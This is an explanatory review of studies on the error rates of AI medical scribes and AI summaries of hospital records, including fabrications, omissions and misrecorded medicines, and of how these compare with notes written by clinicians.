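The researchers used software to sort the findings by similarity, which gave 17 groups. These are the six largest:

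| Group | Findings | Consultations | Scribes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | A, B, C | The patient answered a question about allergies, but the note listed a prescription and no allergy status |
| Invented identity | 93 | 34 | A, B, C | A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Dropped diagnoses | 53 | 22 | A | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice that followed |
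| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | B, C | Pain that "started yesterday" acquired a start date of August 9, 2026 |
| Telephone calls with a physical examination | 42 | 10 | B, C | A rash that the clinician could not examine appeared under examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C | An ECG, a tracing of the heart, appeared as done that day when reception had yet to book it |

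The mistakes with medicines look the most dangerous. One doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note halved the dose to 500 mg. Another note replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for period pain with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that another scribe, working from video of simulated medication histories, recorded the prostate drug dutasteride as solifenacin, which treats an overactive bladder.

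In the census's most alarming case, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin to people who may be having a heart attack, so this error might have led them to withhold it.

The scribes also invented names when the recording was inaudible, and the patient's sex when nobody had mentioned it. One patient was given the name "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

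In a clinic, a scribe could often take the name and sex from the patient's record, but none of these products had access to one. The test setup also partly explains the date errors. In real use, a scribe would have the appointment date and could use it to work out when "yesterday" was, but these scribes counted back from the day of the experiment. The AI reviewers rated only 2 of the 44 date findings as highly important.

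24.8% of the notes had at least one error other than an invented identity or date. This is not an estimate for scribes connected to patient records, because a record might prevent other kinds of error too, and might cause new ones where it conflicts with the consultation audio.

Only Scribe A left out diagnoses in this way. It did so in both of its formats, which suggests a flaw in how that product builds its notes rather than a weakness of AI scribes in general. The omissions still matter, because a later reader could see what the doctor advised but not why.

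The errors in telephone calls are more worrying because they make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The scribe recorded a patient's description of a rash as if a clinician had seen it, and the next doctor would reasonably give that more weight. In the table's example, the clinician had even said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the researchers could not tell how many of their other consultations took place by telephone.

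A test wrongly recorded as done could delay care if colleagues assume somebody has dealt with it. In another group of 14 findings, the notes recorded options as orders. In one, a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed.

Some of the remaining errors would be easy to spot, such as a temperature that a patient had taken at home but the note recorded as a clinic measurement of 13.7°C. Others would pass unnoticed, such as a grandmother's breast cancer recorded as the mother's. A note could also make a warning seem less urgent. One doctor told a patient to get in touch urgently about sudden weight gain, but the note attached this to the instructions for booking a routine appointment.

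### The splint that the doctor took back

One group did not fit the categories that Fox and colleagues took from earlier research. It came from a single consultation in which a doctor was deciding how to support a patient's arm.

The doctor first proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, but immediately switched to a wrist brace, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note read "Thumb spica applied".

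Scribe A treated the doctor's first proposal, a splint, as the decision and ignored the words that cancelled it. Mishearing cannot explain this, because the scribe worked from a written transcript that contained the correction. It also recorded the splint as a finished treatment, when the doctor had only proposed it. Some of the notes even contradicted themselves, with a different plan further down.

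Scribe B made the same kind of error. But the 11 findings in this group come from only about two separate mistakes, too few for the census to show how common the problem is. There is some sign of it in real clinics. Clinicians in Irvine said that a draft might keep the earlier version of a patient's story unless somebody explicitly restated the correction. That could cause frequent errors, because people often correct themselves when they talk. The doctor who chose the brace could spot the mistake by reading the note carefully, but a colleague at the follow-up appointment might wonder why the patient had stopped wearing the splint.

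## How often are AI-written notes wrong, and are people's notes better?

Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31% of the notes in their 2026 census. Other researchers have reported error rates as low as 1.5% and as high as 70%. AI scribes vary in quality, but researchers also count errors in different ways, which could explain much of the gap. These differences in counting also make it hard to compare AI notes with the notes people write, which contain plenty of errors too.

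### What the audits found

Most audits tested systems from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are partly out of date. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial AI scribes with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A trainee doctor and a researcher read each script aloud to the scribe, and the trainee then checked the draft note. The trainees found 127 errors in 44 notes, about three per note, and 31 of the notes (70%) had at least one.

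Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. One note included an ear examination but not which ear was examined. The product with fewer omissions more often included irrelevant or misplaced text. Both products were tested on the same spoken scripts, and the same two researchers classified all the errors, so these differences probably come from the products.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe during real visits. They used it for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. They had no concerns about 68% of those, but judged that 18% left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained a fabrication, and 9.3% misreported or misattributed something from the visit. One draft told a patient with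 ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physicians thought an error could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it.

These physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer notes than the organisers had asked for. They relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and half of them took 38 seconds or less to fill in the rating form. A doctor who has forgotten a detail can't notice it is missing, so the true rate of omissions may well have been higher than 18%.

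The lowest figure, fabrications in 1.47% of the notes' sentences, comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of simulated consultations, mostly the same British ones that appear in the census. Two doctors checked all 12,999 sentences in the 450 notes, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors also judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

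Of the errors counted as fabrications, 30% were distortions, because they contradicted something in the consultation. The doctors thought that 44% of the fabrications could affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions.

All the authors worked for Tortus, a company whose product writes clinical notes, and were trying to improve the product's instructions to the model. The 1.47% is an average over 18 set-ups, good and bad, and appears to include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison. With one of the better set-ups, GPT-4 made one serious fabrication in 25 notes. With another, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, it made 25 such fabrications. The team had expected that extra step to help. The model was the same each time, so knowing which LLM a scribe uses is not enough to predict how accurate its notes will be.

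The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers far more products but only two consultations. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave companies that wanted to sell AI scribes the same recordings of two simulated consultations, and medical professionals read the notes the companies sent back. Of the 20 approved products, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine fabricated something, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

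The approved list took effect in April 2025, so the tests were done before then. The conditions favoured the companies, which produced the notes without anyone watching and could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result, though they had to sign a statement that nobody had edited the notes. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. There was no minimum mark for accuracy, so a company could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

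### Sentences, notes and products

These audits measure different things. The Ontario figures give the share of products that made a given error at least once, which will usually be higher than the share of notes with that error. Seventeen of the 20 products (85%) missed mental health details in at least one test, but only six did so in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had the problem.

The fabrication rate is much higher per note than per sentence. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, and fabrications occur independently, the chance that a 29-sentence note contains none is (1 − 0.0147)^29, or about 65%. The other 35% of notes would contain at least one.

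Fabrications probably cluster, because a confusing consultation or a poor set-up can cause several in one note. That would put the share of affected notes below 35%. The share could be at most 42%, because only 191 sentences across the 450 notes contained fabrications. If we count only the fabrications that could affect care, the calculation that gave 35% gives about 17% of notes.

Counting notes instead of sentences raises the error rate even more for omissions. Each transcript had about 110 sentences, so a rate of 3.45% means nearly four omitted sentences per consultation, and almost every note would have at least one. Five in six of the omissions were minor. The same notes can therefore have an error rate of 1.5%, 17%, 35% or nearly 100%, depending on whether one counts sentences or notes and which errors one includes.

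The reviewers also had different things to check against. The physicians in California worked from memory, while the trainees in Biro's study had just read the script aloud. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, a 2024 study by Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, experts compared each note with a list of everything it should contain. According to a later review, they counted 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions. ChatGPT-4 was probably worse at this work than a purpose-built scribe, but a checklist also reveals many omissions that a busy doctor wouldn't notice or mind.

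### One change to the instructions

To test how much the review standard matters, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 notes from their census again, along with the 1,295 suspected errors that the AI system had found in them. They changed only the instructions, keeping the model, notes, transcripts and settings the same.

The model now had to review the note like someone about to sign it, and keep any point that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one. In the census, it had to reject anything doubtful.

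| Reviewer | Instructions | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the lenient instructions, Claude upheld more than eight times as many errors as with the strict ones, and upheld at least one in nearly every note. It upheld 902 suspected errors that it had previously rejected, and still upheld all those it had upheld before. The choice of reviewer had a smaller effect. With the same strict instructions, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude.

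The instructions also affected which kinds of error counted. Under the strict standard, the AI reviewers upheld only 4% of complaints that text was in the wrong section, while Claude upheld 89% under the lenient standard. Someone tidying a note would move the text, but a reviewer looking for reasons to accept it can easily find one.

A strict count shows that AI scribes make errors that are hard to dispute, while a lenient count gives a better idea of how much a careful clinician would want to fix, but neither gives the true rate. The two clinicians who checked samples for the census accepted as real even the errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, so their own standard was probably closer to the lenient one. However, the AI reviewers had rated all of those errors as important.

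The review standard also helps to explain why omissions made up only 23% of the errors in the census but 54% to 86% in several earlier audits. In the full census, the AI reviewers upheld about a quarter of the suspected fabrications found by searches for fabrications, but only 6% of the suspected omissions found by searches for omissions. They can settle a suspected fabrication by searching the transcript, but for an omission they must judge what belongs in the note. They also rejected a suspected omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejections that the researchers examined. A clinician who looks for allergies in the allergy section might well count it as an omission if they are mentioned only elsewhere.

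When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, they found omissions in 15.4% of them, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues reported. The match could be a coincidence, because one figure comes from AI reviewers with transcripts and the other from doctors relying on memory.

Companies that make these products have seen the same effect. Fox and colleagues report that when Vachhani and colleagues stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as fabrications, the share of notes they flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. In a second company's study, an AI reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help flagged errors in 6.2% of the same notes. Either the AI reviewer flagged too much or the clinicians missed many errors. More human reviewers might not settle which, because in a related study, ten clinicians judging whether flagged errors were real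 had an agreement score of only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A hospital choosing a scribe therefore needs to see the review instructions as well as the error rate. It could also have one team check notes from several products by the same rules, but it would still need a fairly large sample. In the re-reviewed notes, the uncertainty range for the strict rate was 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates were ten percentage points apart.

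### Scoring AI notes against people's notes

The largest comparison of AI scribes with people comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

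People's notes scored higher than the AI scribes' notes in all five cases and on all ten qualities rated. The Hospitalist reports that the gaps were especially large for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. Noise and masks widened the gap. Epocrates reports that the largest difference was in a noisy visit about back pain, where people averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes averaged 20.3.

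The scribes' score of 20.3 is very poor. It covers ten qualities, each scored from 1 to 5, so the average is about 2 points per quality. The result fits the earlier evidence that noise leads to mistakes in transcripts and then in notes. But five visits are too few to show how common such conditions are in clinics, and people's scores are based on only a handful of notes per visit. The published accounts don't give the scribes' versions or the date of the tests, so newer products may do better.

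The clinicians also had an easier job than usual, because they worked from a recording, outside their normal clinics, and had no patient to examine. The study shows that people can write better notes than these AI scribes did, but doctors may not manage it during a busy clinic.

The raters used a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. In the original version, a reader scores a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. "Synthesised" means the note shows the writer understood the patient's condition and could form a plan. The total runs from 9 to 45, but many researchers drop or add items, so totals from different studies are often not comparable.

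The scale measures a note's overall quality, and accuracy is only one of its nine items. A note that gives the wrong dose of a drug can still earn full marks for being organised, succinct and easy to follow. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes an early study in which ChatGPT's notes averaged 35.9 points, compared with 30.4 for typed notes, but 4 of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained something made up. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 study by Ha and colleagues, six products used in Canada all wrote notes of good to excellent quality, but there were still omissions.

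Raters may also use the scale inconsistently. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues, in which two raters scored each of 220 emergency department notes. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, where 1 would mean that both ranked the notes identically and 0 that their scores were unrelated. A note's score depended more on who rated it than on the note. Averaging many raters' scores, as Reddy and colleagues did, reduces this problem. A gap of 23 points is hard to explain by rater error, but small differences are much less convincing.

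### A closer contest

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues' *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025) found a small difference in quality between AI-written and physician-written notes. An AI scribe from Suki, the company behind the research, wrote notes from recordings of 97 real visits from October 2024. Physicians who had not been at the visits wrote a second set from the same recordings and transcripts. Two reviewers from the relevant specialty then scored each pair without knowing which note the AI had written.

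Reviewers gave the physicians' notes an average score of 4.25 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.20. They rated the physicians' notes as more accurate and much more succinct, and the AI notes as more thorough and better organised. They found fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Even so, they preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's note in 39%.

It seems odd that doctors with a recording and a transcript would fabricate something in one out of five notes. They may have added normal findings out of habit or drawn conclusions that nobody had stated. The reviewers had only a yes-or-no question to answer, so they may also have counted other inaccuracies as fabrications, which could have raised both figures. But if they couldn't tell which notes the scribe had written, the 11-point difference is still evidence that the scribe fabricated more.

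This study measured agreement differently from Walker's, so its reviewers' apparently good agreement does not necessarily contradict Walker's result. Its measure depends on how close two reviewers' scores for a note are. If both reviewers give nearly every note a 4 or a 5, they will agree by this measure even if they rank the notes differently, so high agreement does not show that the scale can distinguish a good note from a slightly better one.

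A single physician wrote all the comparison notes for each specialty, so the result also depends heavily on that physician. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the two reviewers preferred the physician's note in 88% and 65% of cases. In cardiology, they preferred the AI note in 70% and 50%. The AI scribe may have been better at cardiology, or the gynaecologist may have written better notes than the cardiologist.

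Asgari and colleagues also asked clinicians to write notes from transcripts, and had their doctors check these in the same way as GPT-4's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications but fewer omissions than GPT-4's. Palm and colleagues found the opposite on both counts, if thoroughness is a fair guide to omissions. Both teams worked for companies that sell these products, and neither compared more than a few human writers, so their results are not enough to conclude that people or AI systems are generally more prone to either error.

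AI notes have also scored higher than clinicians' notes overall. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians' notes averaged 34.6 out of 40 and AI notes from the same outpatient appointments averaged 37.1. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. The study compared only 18 pairs, but the clinicians' notes reflected their current practice, whereas Reddy's clinicians wrote theirs for a study. AI scribes may compare better with everyday notes than with notes people write with time to spare.

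Some doctors would otherwise have a human scribe, so for them the relevant comparison is between AI and scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared Abridge's AI product with human scribes. The notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children. Physicians also added more text to the AI notes and spent longer on them.

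### Errors in ordinary records

Long before AI scribes, researchers compared doctors' notes with recordings of the visits and found many errors. In one study, actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits with 36 physicians. The physicians left out 455 findings and falsely recorded 181, or about four omissions and nearly two false entries per visit.

The later study *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) used film of 49 visits by real patients to 11 clinicians who worked for the US Department of Veterans Affairs and had no scribes. Nearly half the notes contained information that the researchers expected to find in the transcript but could not. The notes omitted most of the issues patients had raised, and four had no assessment or plan.

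Some of the unsupported information may have been true but not said aloud. The researchers mainly suspected that it came from templates, which can fill a note with standard text such as normal examination findings. If the clinician doesn't check that text, the note may describe an examination that never happened. AI scribes also describe examinations that never happened, though for different reasons.

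The study also found that 92% of notes properly covered the discussion when a clinician brought up a psychological or social issue, but only 45% did when the patient brought it up. Notes were missing what patients said about their mental health before AI scribes existed, so the problem in Ontario's results is not new. An AI scribe should be able to fix it, though, because it records the patient's remarks whether or not the doctor follows up on them.

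The notes still scored well on the PDQI-9, averaging 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, even though many contained information that the researchers could not verify. This is another reason not to treat a high PDQI-9 score as proof of a low error rate.

Hospital notes can be worse. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals, where junior doctors, usually in their first year, took notes while senior doctors talked to patients. The researchers identified 1,230 points that could seriously affect a patient's progress or delay their discharge if nobody wrote them down. The notes got 67.6% right and 4.1% wrong, and left out 28.3%.

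Some of the errors look just like those of an AI scribe. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", but the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". A surgeon wanted to remove a urinary drain because of the risk of infection, but the note said the catheter and drain should stay in. Another note recorded 20 millilitres of fluid from an abdominal drain as 280.

The least accurate junior doctor got 35.5% of the important points right and the most accurate got 88.9%. More experience in the job made no measurable difference. An AI scribe might do better than the weakest note-takers and worse than the best. Ward rounds are also hard for software because several people talk at once, so a scribe that works in a quiet consulting room won't necessarily work there.

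Subtracting these rates from the AI ones would be a mistake, because the ward-round team counted important points, the Veterans Affairs team judged whole notes, and neither tested an AI scribe. The studies do show that the notes an AI scribe replaces are often incomplete and sometimes false. A scribe that makes mistakes could therefore still improve the record, but we can't tell whether it does from the error rate of AI notes alone.

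### What a fair comparison needs

To settle the question, researchers would have to compare AI notes with people's notes from the same consultations and review both to the same standard. The consultations should be real or realistic, with the usual noise, accents and interruptions. Clinicians should write their notes in their normal working time, because in most services they write them without a recording and while other patients wait.

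The comparison should also include the AI draft after the clinician has edited it, since that version enters the record. The general practice study described earlier looked at notes to which GPs had added findings by hand, but the large audits and the comparisons by Reddy's team and by Suki examined only the drafts. Taylor Anderson, who led an earlier test of five scribes, slightly overstated the gap in telling Federal Practitioner that no current research examined edited notes. Checking both versions would show how many errors the clinician removed, and whether the edited note was better than the one the clinician would have written alone.

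Each writer also needs access to the same information. Clinicians normally know the patient's history and can open the record, while none of the scribes in the census could. If a hospital's scribe is connected to the record, the test version should be too. Reviewers need more than a transcript, or they will mark true observations as fabrications whenever the clinician did not say them aloud. Video would help reviewers check some of these observations, and the clinician could explain others soon after the visit.

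Reviewers should not know whether a person or an AI wrote each note, although they may recognise AI notes by their length and layout. Putting all the notes into one format would make them harder to identify, but would also hide differences in organisation that matter to readers. One group could count errors in the reformatted notes while another judges the readability of the originals.

The results should separate harmless slips from errors that could change a patient's care. An AI note with three wrong dates may be safer than a doctor's note with one missing allergy, but the AI note would look worse on a simple count of errors. The study would also need many clinicians, because the junior doctors in Australia differed so much. It would need to record the version of each AI product too.

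The hardest condition to meet may be getting clinicians to write as they normally do. The doctors on the Australian ward rounds knew they were being filmed, and the researchers suspect that doctors' notes are even less accurate when nobody is watching. Clinicians would have less reason to take special care over any one note if researchers recorded consultations for several months and chose only afterwards which notes to check.

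## How reliable are AI summaries of an existing medical record?

An AI scribe produces a note from one conversation, whereas a system that summarises a medical record works from text that many people have written over days or years, much of it repeated and some of it wrong. The summariser avoids speech recognition errors but must leave out far more, so its reliability depends mostly on how well it selects what to include.

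Developers choose which documents the model receives, and the summary can draw only on those. For example, a tool at Stanford used only doctors' notes, so it missed some laboratory results stored elsewhere. The model then has to pick out what matters to a particular reader. After a hospital stay, a GP may want to know which tablets changed and why, while a nursing home needs to know whether the patient can walk to the bathroom.

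Repetition makes this harder, because doctors often build today's note by copying yesterday's. Epic's record system, which many hospitals use, logs the origin of every character in a note. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* used those logs to separate copied text from template text and from words doctors typed or dictated. A model that receives only the finished notes can't make that distinction. If a statement appears in ten notes, ten doctors may have checked it, or one may have written it and nine pasted it.

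### Two comparisons with physicians

For *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers at UCSF randomly selected 100 hospital stays of three to six days. In July 2024, they compared the physicians' discharge narratives with new ones that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the notes for the same stays. The 22 physicians who reviewed the narratives did not know which ones GPT-4 Turbo had written. For each stay, two hospital doctors checked both versions for errors against the full set of notes, which makes the comparison fairer than one that treats the physician's version as correct.

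| | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Fabrications per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The difference in overall quality between the AI and physician summaries could easily be due to chance, and reviewers had no clear preference. But the AI summaries averaged about one more error each, and omissions account for about four-fifths of that difference. Physicians fabricated details about as often as GPT-4 Turbo did, though they may have known some of those details first-hand.

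Both averages fall below the lowest level of harm on the scale, where 1 stands for distress or inconvenience and 4 for possible permanent harm. Individual AI errors were about as dangerous as individual physician errors (1.35 against 1.34), so the AI summaries probably scored worse overall because they contained more errors. Despite the low averages, six AI errors and five physician errors scored 4 or more, and ten of those eleven were omissions.

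The researchers excluded patients who had moved between specialties and any stay whose notes were too long for the version of GPT-4 they had at the time. The result therefore covers fairly simple admissions. Summaries are probably most useful, and hardest to write, for more complex ones.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied how much work a draft summary needs. They tested a tool built into Epic's software on 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health in New York from December 2023. Ten residents, who are doctors in specialist training, spent ten minutes with each patient's record, then had three minutes to improve a hospital course summary without knowing whether a physician or the AI had written it.

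The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. These percentages are the number of characters that residents added, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. The AI drafts were about a quarter longer, which lowers their percentage. The raw counts of changed characters, 617 for the AI text and 782 for the physicians' text, varied too much to show a real difference.

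Light editing is also hard to interpret. A resident may leave a sentence alone because it is right or because three minutes is too short to find the error. Eight senior hospital doctors then made 200 paired comparisons of the edited versions, still without knowing which came from the AI. They judged the AI versions more complete and about equally concise and easy to follow. On avoiding fabrications and other false entries, they preferred the physician's version 52 times and the AI's 19 times, and saw no difference 129 times. They rated the physician's version only slightly better in 43 of those 52 cases.

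So some AI errors remained after editing. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried doctors to let more mistakes through, which would be a form of automation bias.

Many of the errors concerned the order of events because the tool's models could not take in a whole admission at once. Instead, GPT-3.5 summarised each longer note, then GPT-4 merged those summaries into one for each day and described what had changed from one day to the next. Dates could easily become wrong over these three rounds of summarising. Newer models can read much longer records in one go, so this weakness has largely disappeared.

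The two studies differ on completeness. Reviewers at UCSF found the AI summaries less comprehensive than the physicians', while reviewers at NYU found them more comprehensive. The NYU team had spent six weeks refining its instructions for the AI to cover the patient's presentation, treatment and condition at discharge. The NYU physicians' summaries also varied widely in length, while the AI's were all close to 280 words. AI summaries that always cover the same topics will look thorough next to physicians' summaries that are sometimes only three lines long.

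### Drafts that doctors could use or ignore

Unlike those two studies, a Stanford pilot put AI text into real patients' records. The pilot began on August 1, 2025, and ran for ten weeks on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the physicians received a new draft for every patient each morning and could ignore it. The tool ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note, refined it with the other notes in date order, then checked it for fabrications and linked each statement to its source.

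The unit discharged 384 patients during the pilot, and physicians used the AI text in 219 of the final summaries (57%). In detailed feedback on 100 drafts, they reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They judged that 88 could have gone out unedited without any potential for harm, that one was likely to cause moderate harm, and that none was likely to cause severe harm.

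One draft summary correctly described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could have mistaken the tablets for the rest of the treatment. Two independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

These figures probably make the tool look better than it is. Physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so the sample contains few of the drafts they rejected. They also judged each draft just after deciding whether to use it, and a busy doctor may not search the whole chart for something the draft left out. The study had no comparison group of summaries that physicians wrote unaided.

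The feedback is more useful for showing what the drafts left out. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the gaps were mostly plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that the draft mentioned but did not stress enough. Many review standards would not count the last of these as an omission. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) adds that many missing items were events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A later draft with access to more of the record could include these, but a better model alone could not.

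A summary can also include something the doctor would have missed. April Liang, one of the Stanford physicians, sometimes first met long-stay patients shortly before they went home. In one case, the draft mentioned an anaemia that had little to do with the admission but that the patient's primary care team needed to know about.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in Seoul of a much smaller model, based on Meta's Llama 3, that runs on a hospital's own computers. The task was also easier. The team gave the model only the first emergency record and either the request for a specialist's opinion or the list of prescriptions, because they had judged these sources reliable. In a simulated record system, six emergency doctors wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand, took an hour's break, and then edited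 the AI drafts for the same cases.

Three other doctors rated the results. On a five-point scale for correctness, the unedited drafts averaged 4.45, the edited ones 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. Completeness followed the same order, but editing made the drafts more concise. The differences are small, the raters did not agree closely about correctness, and most of the advantage over handwritten notes became uncertain when the team used only the raters' first look at each case.

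The team also audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one fabrication. To see whether the omissions mattered, they checked the notes the six doctors had written by hand for the same cases. Of those 36 notes, 21 (58%) left out the same item as the model's draft. Song and colleagues infer that the missing details were not very important. That is plausible, but the other 15 notes included them. The comparison also did not count details that the model included and the doctors left out, so it can't show whether the model or the doctors omit more.

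The fabrication was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. The doctors had already written up the same patient by hand, so they were more likely to notice the error than a doctor usually would be.

### From fabrication to omission

Fabrication was the first worry about AI summaries and the main weakness of the NYU tool, but omissions are far more common in most of the other evidence. GPT-4 Turbo left out between seven and eight things for each one it made up, and the Seoul model left out six. At Stanford, 25 drafts had omissions and two had fabrications. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on chart summaries built into their record system. The comments were mostly positive, and complaints were more often about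 missing or confusing information than about fabrications.

These studies counted errors differently, so the ratios do not show a trend. The clearest evidence on newer models comes from *Synthetic Hospital* (September 2026), by Park, Chen and Dettmers. They built 1,268 fictional patients from medical exam questions, so they knew what was supposed to be true of each patient. Ten physicians compared five of these charts with five real ones and could not tell them apart better than chance.

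Ten models then summarised the charts of 200 patients. Fabrication rates ranged from 0.1% to 0.9%. The models left out many more of the findings that they should have included, from 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 62% for Gemma 3, the smallest model. GPT-5.3 left out 51%. Fox and colleagues used newer Claude and GPT models in their census, so the best models available today may do better.

The low fabrication rate may be a little optimistic, since the charts contained no deliberate contradictions or documentation errors. Fabrications and distortions can also be hard to notice. In the study of built-in chart summaries, one summary changed the description of a narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe", which could push a doctor towards treatment that the patient doesn't need. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, describes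 an AI summary that attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to "worsening control". The doctor had in fact raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Raters in that study found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

### What "half the findings" means

An omission rate of about 50% sounds disastrous, but the figure depends on a list of what a summary should contain. Park and colleagues made each list in several steps. A model read every exam question that went into a patient's history and labelled each finding as key, supporting, background or distractor. The researchers pooled the key findings, removed duplicates and kept no more than 20, which left an average of 18.8 per patient. Software then searched the summary for each one, allowing for abbreviations and negatives. The omission rate is the share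 it did not find:

omission rate = 1 − (key findings in the summary ÷ key findings on the list)

If a list has 20 findings and the summary mentions 11, the omission rate is 45%.

A finding counts as key if it helps to answer the exam question, usually by pointing to the diagnosis. Many readers no longer need it once the diagnosis is made. One fictional patient, a 58-year-old man, had a burst appendix with septic shock, then a diabetic crisis eight months later, and then respiratory failure in intensive care. His key findings include abdominal pain, fever, and rebound tenderness, which is pain that sharpens when the doctor stops pressing on the abdomen. A summary saying "perforated appendicitis with septic shock" would lose marks for omitting the tenderness, although any doctor could guess that he had it.

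The limit of 20 also excludes every finding from the man's third admission, because the first two fill the list. A summary that concentrated on his respiratory failure would score badly, even though the next doctor to see him would probably care most about it. The models were told to describe the patient's current problems and how his illness had developed, and a good answer could leave out much of this list.

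The measure also doesn't penalize length, so a model could score perfectly by copying out the whole chart. Park and colleagues call their main score for summaries F1, a name normally used for a score that balances finding everything against including nothing superfluous. But for each of the ten models, the score and the omission rate add up to 1, so the score is just the share of listed findings that the summary contains.

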